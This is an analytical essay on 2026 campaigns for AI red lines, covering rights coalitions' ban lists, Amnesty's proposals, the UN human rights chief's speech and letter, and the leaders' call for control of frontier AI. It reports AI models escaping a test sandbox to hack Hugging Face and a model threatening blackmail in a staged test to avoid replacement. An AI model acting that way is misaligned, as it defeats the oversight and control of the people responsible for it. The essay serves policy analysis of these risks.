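Three weeks after the Dialogue, five coalitions, including these two, published a joint list of cases in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted the co-chairs to state in their summary that there was clear or emerging consensus for a ban or moratorium in these cases.

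| Who and when | What they wanted banned, suspended or halted | Pandemics | Self-replication | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Rights Coalition, May | Practices that breach human rights law, with no list | No | No | No |
| Global Partners Digital, July | Biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, manipulative or exploitative systems | No | No | No |
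| Access Now, July | AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian or human rights law | No | No | No |
| Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, July | Remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware, AI-driven autonomous weapons | No | No | No |
| Five coalitions, 31 July | Biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative or deceptive design, AI that enables lethal force, targeting without meaningful human control, AI that adds to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Yes, as a biological threat | No | Only in targeting |

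The joint list, written by rights groups, therefore covers a mix of harms. An AI system that helped somebody engineer a pandemic would fall under its last item. The list omits predictive policing, and its ban on social scoring covers only systems that lead to "detrimental or adverse treatment", wording close to the EU's. The coalitions call the list illustrative, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone had changed their mind.

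Outside the five coalitions, the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) came closest to expressing the fear of losing control of AI. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warns of large-scale harm through accidents, malicious use or "loss of control in high-stakes contexts", and asks governments to agree on when to pause or prohibit deployment. IHRB may have been thinking of a hospital or a power grid more than a superintelligence.

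None of the lists bans impersonation by name either, although a rule against deceptive design could cover a chatbot that hides what it is. WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, raised the other kind of impersonation, in which synthetic media mimics a particular person. In *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, WITNESS asks for technical records of a video's origin and edits. It also published a report that week on the surveillance risks of such records. A record that proves a protest video is real might also help the police find whoever filmed it.

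### From three conditions to a ban

Lampell told the Dialogue that red lines were "not a radical proposition", and Global Partners Digital wrote much the same. They believe that human rights law already implies the bans. The argument has four steps:

1. People have rights to privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and equal treatment. Governments may restrict some of these rights, including privacy and assembly.
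2. A restriction has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. That is, it needs a basis in clear and public law, it must serve a legitimate aim that gentler means would not achieve, and the harm must not be excessive for the benefit.
3. If a particular use of AI fails any of these conditions, the government must change it or stop it.
4. If no law, safeguard or redesign could ever make that kind of use pass, the government must ban it altogether.

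Much depends on the last step in live facial recognition in public places. For example, a railway station's cameras might compare the faces of 50,000 people a day with a list of 500 suspects, two of whom pass through on an average day.

Lawfulness is the easiest condition to meet. A parliament can pass an act that sets out who may go on the list, who approves it and when the police must delete the images. Necessity is harder, because the cameras fail that condition if officers could catch the same two people by visiting their known addresses. Proportionality weighs finding those two people against measuring the faces of 49,998 others. If the software raises a false alarm for one innocent traveller in 1,000, officers also stop about 50 innocent travellers a day. Engineers can reduce the false alarms, but the software still has to examine everyone to find the people on the list. An ordinary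 deployment of this kind probably fails the test.

Suppose someone abducted a girl this morning. A judge lets the police search live camera feeds for six hours, looking only for her face and the suspect's, and they delete everything else immediately. Many courts would accept that, and the EU already allows live searches for abduction victims. If even one deployment passes the test, the total ban in step four does not follow from the test alone.

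Rights groups need a further premise about how governments behave. The cameras stay up after the girl is home, the public can't see whose faces are on the current watchlist, and people who fear they are on it may stay away from a demonstration. Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* cites *Zakharov v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that, where safeguards are missing, the mere threat of secret surveillance can interfere with the rights of everyone who might be a target. This is a good argument for a ban without exceptions, but it relies on evidence about police forces as well as legal principle, and a government that trusts its police will reject it.

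Amnesty's example of highly invasive spyware fits step four better. This software gives its operator access to a person's whole phone by default, and the operator cannot limit it to what a judge has authorised. It also hides its traces, so nobody can check afterwards what the operator took. A warrant would not fix these problems, because they are part of the software's design.

The three conditions fit a model that helps make a pathogen much less naturally, because they apply to restrictions on rights, usually by a state. A student who asks a chatbot how to make influenza more contagious is endangering other people's lives, but she is not restricting their rights under a law that a court could examine. The state's duty to protect life is a better legal basis. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that this duty extends to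 reasonably foreseeable threats from private individuals. It also called the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with the right to life. A government that knew a model gave real help with such a weapon and did nothing would arguably be in breach of this duty.

The ban itself would then have to meet the three conditions, because it would also restrict a virologist who needs the model to design a vaccine. The government would have to show that filters, access for vetted scientists only, or checks on orders of synthetic DNA would not be enough. They might not be, particularly if anyone can download the model. But human rights law could well require strict controls on a pathogen model instead of a red line. The five coalitions' wording covers only systems that "meaningfully enhance" the threat, and laboratories are better placed than courts to decide which ones do.

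Self-replication fits the test even less well, because a model that has copied itself may not yet have harmed anybody. Both the Global Digital Justice Forum and the five coalitions want a precautionary approach, which permits restrictions before anyone has proved harm, as the baseline for developing AI. That approach would also cover self-replication, but the groups have applied it to environmental damage and human rights risks, not to machines that escape their operators.

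### The session of 8 July

The day after the Dialogue, 180 people met for a day of workshops at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Seventy came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. The Global Digital Rights Coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the UN human rights office jointly ran the one hour of the programme that was about red lines.

Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants wanted a shared definition of a red line, drawn from human rights law and the experience of affected communities, and wanted to close the loopholes in the EU's AI Act. They also argued that scale matters, because cumulative effects can make a use inherently objectionable. This argument works well for surveillance, since 10,000 face-reading cameras across a city are different from one at the door of a bank vault. Their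 other example, the construction of enormous data centres, is less convincing. A data centre may take too much water from a local river, but a limit on water use would deal with that, whatever the computers are doing.

Participants also called on policymakers to use what human rights groups have already documented about AI harms, "rather than waiting for scientific consensus to act". The Statement on Superintelligence asks that nobody build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. Under both demands, scientific disagreement would be no excuse for going ahead.

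The participants are right about surveillance. A man whom police arrested because of a false match does not need computer scientists to agree that this was wrong. The participants' advice is harder to follow for engineered pathogens or self-replication, because there are no victims to interview and policymakers must rely mostly on experiments and expert judgement. Global Partners Digital seems to have recognised this, since it asked the UN's new scientific panel to prioritise evidence on high-risk AI capabilities as well as uses.

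Another workshop that day produced the nearest thing to a demand about loss of control. According to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, one group of participants said that developers of increasingly autonomous systems should be obliged to make them controllable by design, and complained that this requirement had slipped down the agenda. The same group suggested starting with a minimum set of prohibitions, for example on child sexual exploitation material, and finding signatories within a year. A second group raised biometric surveillance, manipulative products and lethal force. The discussions were confidential, so there is no way to tell whether those who asked for controllability were rights advocates.

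The co-chairs' summary came out later. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists access to AI, capacity, and the protection of human rights and children among the recurring themes, but no specific prohibition.

### Amnesty on surveillance and generative AI

Amnesty International, which is not a member of the Global Digital Rights Coalition, has a longer list of prohibitions than any the coalitions took to Geneva. It wrote its surveillance submission in November 2025 for a UN expert on freedom of assembly who was preparing a report to the Human Rights Council. Amnesty posted the submission in January 2026.

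Amnesty International wants governments to ban the production, transfer and use of highly invasive spyware and of facial recognition for identification. For all other spyware, it asks for a moratorium until adequate safeguards exist. It also lists AI tools that are incompatible with human rights or pose unacceptable risks to them:

- biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting;
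- facial recognition databases built by scraping images from the internet or from security cameras;
- automated profiling of migrants as security threats, and predictive systems used to stop migration;
- predictive policing, whether of individuals or of places;
- social scoring;
- the export of any of these systems.

Most of the examples behind the list are of government actions. Hungary changed its law so that police could use facial recognition on people at Pride marches, and the Serbian authorities used spyware against protesters.

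In May 2026, Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* called for a ban on standalone generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, whose makers scraped the web unlawfully, because building them this way invades the privacy of huge numbers of people. The argument, as with spyware, is that the violation lies in how the product is built, so no rule about its use can repair it. The accompanying press release, *Enormous Data Pipelines Powering Major Generative AI Systems* (2026), applies the charge to major generative AI systems.

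If Amnesty is right that the scraping was unlawful, its ban would remove many of the leading models from the market. A strict reading of the Global Call's behavioural red lines would do the same, but the remedies are different. A company could satisfy Amnesty by training a new model entirely on licensed books, yet that model might still be able to copy itself or help with a pathogen. Proving that a model could do neither would not resolve Amnesty's objection to the photographs and private posts the company had collected.

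### Whether the idea came from the Global Call

The Global Digital Rights Coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, Global Partners Digital and Access Now do not cite the Global Call in their submissions and statements for Geneva. The five coalitions' joint list and Amnesty's surveillance submission don't cite it either. Campaigners often borrow ideas without crediting them, so this proves little by itself, and the sources they do cite are more informative.

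Both coalitions rely on a 2021 report in which the UN human rights office called for moratoria on high-risk AI systems and a ban on those that cannot comply with human rights law. Lampell cited UNESCO's Recommendation from the same year and a 2024 resolution in which the General Assembly asked states not to use AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. All three texts predate the Call. Amnesty supports much of its list with a footnote to its own April 2024 advice to the Council of Europe, and ARTICLE 19, a member of the coalition, published its report on AI red lines the same year.

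The groups also appear to have borrowed wording from one another. Global Partners Digital, Lampell and the five coalitions all ask for clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose "unacceptable risks to human rights". The first two belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, which helped write the joint list.

The best evidence of influence comes from Delhi, where the Call's organisers held a workshop during the AI summit of February 2026. Two weeks after the summit, Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) reported that people on the sidelines had suggested "clarifying redlines for certain AI capacities and uses". This pairing is very close to the Call's behaviours and uses. Global Partners Digital then described the American government's break with Anthropic as proof that such limits were urgent. Its four examples in July were all familiar from rights campaigns.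 The organisation probably saw the discussion of red lines, which the Call had helped to start, as a chance to propose prohibitions that rights groups already wanted.

The Global Digital Justice Forum had more direct contact. On 18 February, the same day as the Call's Delhi session, it held a roundtable on red lines with several partners, including The Future Society, which helps to run the Call. The 49 listed participants included staff from Paradigm Initiative, which had signed the Call, and from Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy. But *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), an account of the roundtable, criticises the usual idea of a red line as too narrow. It gives a ban on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as an example of a narrow red line, and objects that the emphasis on "AI safety" limits governance to technical and often speculative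 risks.

The rights groups propose their own red lines against mass surveillance, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, and AI systems that exceed ecological limits or depend on workers viewing traumatic material without protection. Participants in the forum clearly knew about the Call's idea, and they mainly responded by disputing it.

That makes the item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in the joint list of 31 July more surprising. Neither of the two coalitions had asked for it in May. The joint list cites two Human Rights Council resolutions in support of the ban on biometric surveillance, but gives no such reference for this item. The item seems to have come from people who worry about catastrophe, though not necessarily from the Call. One of the other three coalitions may have proposed it, or it may have come from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific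 review that the Global Digital Justice Forum had cited in its submission. The Future Society, by comparison, says openly that participants in its 2025 roundtable were building on the Global Call.

On balance, the rights groups were mostly continuing work begun years earlier, and the Call's main contribution was probably that it had already made diplomats familiar with the phrase "red lines". But the two campaigns overlapped. Paradigm Initiative signed the Call, which warned that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and it also belongs to the coalition that asked the UN to look beyond "hypothetical future risks".

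## The UN rights chief and the appeals of September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared the fear of "industry insiders" that advanced AI might be an existential risk. Two months earlier, rights groups in Geneva had asked the UN to put existing harms ahead of "hypothetical future risks". Later in September, a group of national leaders called for human control of frontier AI (the most capable models), and organisations close to the Global Call published a statement about AI that improves itself.

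### A speech and a letter

AI took up a few paragraphs of Türk's half-hour speech, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), which was mostly about war, inequality and repression. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He asked for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to come together around "agreed red lines".

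He also said that technology leaders talk about freedom but mean "the freedom to exploit our data", and he wanted governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Elsewhere in the speech, he called for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, after reports that autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians. He described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia.

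The speech therefore lists different kinds of harm, but Türk did not connect surveillance with the red lines or say what the lines should be. His two examples are both behaviours of an AI system. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the EU's prohibitions all concern how people use AI on other people, whereas Türk described limits on what a system may be able to do. That focus is odd coming from a human rights official whose office had for years asked for bans on uses.

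Türk also addressed fewer countries than the Global Call had. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and a few other countries supply essential parts. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. A pact among these countries could restrain nearly all frontier development before the rest of the UN agreed. It would do much less about mass surveillance, because police facial recognition does not require a frontier model.

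Some accounts of the speech are unreliable on details. Türk did not name any company, although The Next Web reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Reuters, in a story carried by Citizen Digital (2026), mentioned those firms only as background. The UN's shortened version, UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, includes the red lines but omits the sentence about existential risk, his gravest reason for wanting them.

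A week later, Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He wrote that companies' self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He considered the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security under threat, according to the UN News report in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wanted the countries that host frontier companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to require human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways a product might violate rights and dealing with them. He also asked the United States and China to align their approaches so that neither would gain by having weaker rules.

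Türk uses "existential" more loosely in the letter than in the speech. He wrote that the race towards more powerful AI brings "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which could cover a lost job or a leaked medical record as well as extinction. The speech is probably the better source for a warning about the end of humanity.

Türk also argued that AI risks should primarily be judged by their impact on human rights. On this view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would violate everyone's right to life, so a rights official can worry about it without a separate theory about future generations. AlgorithmWatch's objections to longtermism would not apply to him. But a government that accepts this principle still has to set priorities, such as whether to send its one good team of inspectors to an AI laboratory or to the interior ministry.

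### From bias to existential risk

Türk had already warned in late 2025 that generative AI could become a modern-day Frankenstein's monster. The dangers he described were more familiar than a creation turning on its maker. Kurdistan24's *UN Rights Chief Warns Generative AI Could Become “A Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster”* lists threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and the right to work.

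In February 2026, at the AI summit in Delhi, the UN rights chief still put ordinary rights harms first. *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026) summarises his key points there, including the claim that inequity, bias and discrimination are the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid expansion. Existential risk probably became a theme of his between that trip and September, although he could already have been privately worried about extinction without counting it as a human rights risk.

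The order of events helps to narrow down what changed his mind.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could it have influenced the speech? |
|---|---|---|
| June | The UN's scientific panel on AI warns of "catastrophic harm" | Yes |
| June | Türk's office publishes a report on human rights and digital technologies | Yes |
| July | OpenAI agents hack the platform Hugging Face during a test | Yes |
| July | Staff of AI companies publish a letter about slowing AI progress | Yes |
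| 7 September | Türk speaks to the Human Rights Council | – |
| 8 September | A researcher resigns from Anthropic, warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | No |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes pacing AI development | No |
| 14 September | Türk sends his letter | – |

The July hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the best candidate. OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached the platform. Fifteen American state attorneys general then demanded that evidence be preserved. Reuters described the attackers as a swarm of agents and reported that Türk's spokesperson cited the incident as a sign that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The hack also closely matches Türk's first example of AI that is too powerful.

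Türk's second example cannot explain the timing, because it was public knowledge nine months before he called bias the biggest risk. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that, in a staged test with invented emails, its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes threaten to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. An attack on a real company seems to have worried Türk more than a bad result in a laboratory, which is reasonable, because nobody could dismiss the attack as an artefact of a test.

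Türk's "industry insiders" may be the people who signed the July letter. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. But Türk did not identify the insiders, and AI executives had been warning about extinction since at least 2023.

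According to a timeline in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the UN's own scientific panel also warned in June of catastrophic harm from AI, whether a system acts alone or somebody misuses it. Türk welcomed the panel in his speech, so he presumably knew its findings. With a scientific source inside the UN, he could raise the subject without relying on campaigners.

His office's own work explains the September letter's demand for human rights due diligence. The office's report of 18 June, described in the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, treats due diligence as the basis for governing AI throughout a system's life. But due diligence is a method for finding and reducing harms, and applying it would not necessarily lead an office to conclude that AI might end humanity.

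The case that Türk drew on the 2025 appeals is weaker. He did not mention the Global Call or the Statement on Superintelligence in his speech. Like the Global Call's organisers, he asked for red lines and independent verification, but he set no deadline. His office could also have picked up the phrase "red lines" from events it took part in. One of its directors, Peggy Hicks, opened the human rights session of the July dialogue, according to the United Nations transcript, and the next day the office helped run a session on red lines with two coalitions of rights groups. Those groups wanted prohibitions on surveillance and social scoring, whereas Türk used the phrase with examples from the other tradition.

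So the incidents of 2026 best explain why he began to talk about existential risk. The appeals may have made it easier for him to ask for red lines, since diplomats had been hearing the term for a year.

### Twenty-two leaders and no mention of rights

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published an appeal to companies and governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it warn that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They want AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and make three demands:

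- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

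The text does not mention human rights, but it does say that people must develop and use AI in line with international law, which includes human rights treaties. A government that uses AI to track peaceful protesters might therefore be acting against the call. But those treaties already bound the signatories, and none of the three demands concerns surveillance, discrimination or privacy. An independent evaluator would check a model for safety and security risks, and would have no particular reason to ask whether a ministry could use it to write notes on people at a demonstration.

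The leaders also left out most of the well-known catastrophic harms, including extinction, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. Their call is a response to the summer's incidents, which makes it easier to sign than either of the 2025 appeals.

The leaders' call also contains no red line. Under the Global Call's example, a developer would break a prohibition as soon as its model was able to copy itself onto rented servers without permission. Once a model had done so, the new institution proposed in the leaders' call would bring states together to talk, if governments had created it. The word "mandatory" is also unclear, because the call addresses its demand for tests to companies, and a company can change a rule it makes for itself.

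Reports of the number of signatories vary. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. They were 18 heads of state or government, two of them Finnish; the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates; and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission. The call remained open to other leaders.

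The list extends beyond Europe to Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. It also includes governments that a ban on mass surveillance might have driven away. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has linked spyware attacks on government critics to the authorities in Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Spain. The drafters have not said whether they considered including rights, and they may have wanted a short text about one problem. But the text is what one would expect if the leaders were looking for dangers that none of them wanted to defend.

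The United States and China, the two countries Türk singled out, did not sign at launch. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) notes that on 22 September President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In the same week, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, which was more international cooperation than Trump would accept.

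### Limits on self-improving AI

The leaders did not ask for limits on recursive self-improvement, but three other appeals that month did. Türk's letter was one, according to Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wrote that countries should press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, as Türk had urged, until researchers learn how to make it safe. Aguirre wanted governments to halt self-improvement.

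The third was a statement of 24 September from AI Safety Connect, which hosted the Global Call's Delhi session, and two of the Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society. It mentions rights violations in its opening, but its first demand is limits on AI that improves itself. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise listed rights among its reasons for concern and demanded a technical limit.

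This was a considerable change for the Global Call's organisers. In 2025, CeSIA's director had thought it probably "suicidal" to name a specific red line, but a year later CeSIA put one behaviour ahead of everything else. The hack and the growing debate about pacing had presumably made this easier to agree on. A smaller group may also find it easier to choose a priority than a campaign that wants former presidents, journalists and rights organisations to sign the same text.

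A limit on self-improvement would help rights advocates only indirectly. It could delay AI that would let a government do without its clerks and informers, but it would not affect the face-recognition software that police already use. Brakel's version is also not a red line in the strict sense, since companies could resume once the research was done. His other proposals also concerned developers. He wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and he warned governments against giving AI companies a liability shield, which would protect them from lawsuits.

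### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Next Web noted in September that no such agreement existed. By early December, governments had made several promises about AI safety, but none met the demand.

The most detailed text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), came out of talks in Paris on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of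 control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

This would help enforce a behavioural red line, because inspectors in different countries would need comparable tests to decide whether a model had crossed it. But a shared test does not determine what should be done with a model that fails. Of the six governments, only France had not already supported the September call.

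Four civil society organisations also signed in Paris. Classified by their main work, three are AI safety organisations (AI Safety Connect, SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero), and the fourth, the French think tank Ifri, is classed as "other". None is a rights organisation. Four is far too few for a serious comparison with the Global Call's 100 organisations, 5% of which were rights organisations, and the declaration is still open. Still, the list fits the pattern that civil society participants at these meetings mostly work on AI safety.

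Autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples, came closest to formal negotiations. Türk's office and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for warning about extinction, sought the same prohibition on them. In September, they sponsored a forum in New York with The Elders, the Red Cross and six governments, where ministers and UN officials called for talks on a binding treaty. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Their experts have two years to write the text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

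The newest proposal came on 30 November, when the UK Prime Minister's Office published a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It set out Andy Burnham's plan for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20, the forum of the largest economies, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Surveillance is not one of the announced subjects, though a rights advocate could try to include limits on police surveillance under human oversight.

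Under the British timetable, the compact cannot meet the Global Call's deadline. Even the weaker outcomes in the organisers' FAQ look unlikely. The General Assembly adopts many resolutions in December, so one welcoming red lines is barely possible, but work on it would be starting very late. Neither the leaders' call nor the Paris declaration launches treaty talks, because exploring an institution and comparing test results both fall short of negotiating a treaty.

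The G20 has an advantage over the September call because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so Burnham would need the agreement of both China and an American president who has rejected international AI governance. Members might agree to a principle as general as human control, but almost certainly not to a ban on mass surveillance.
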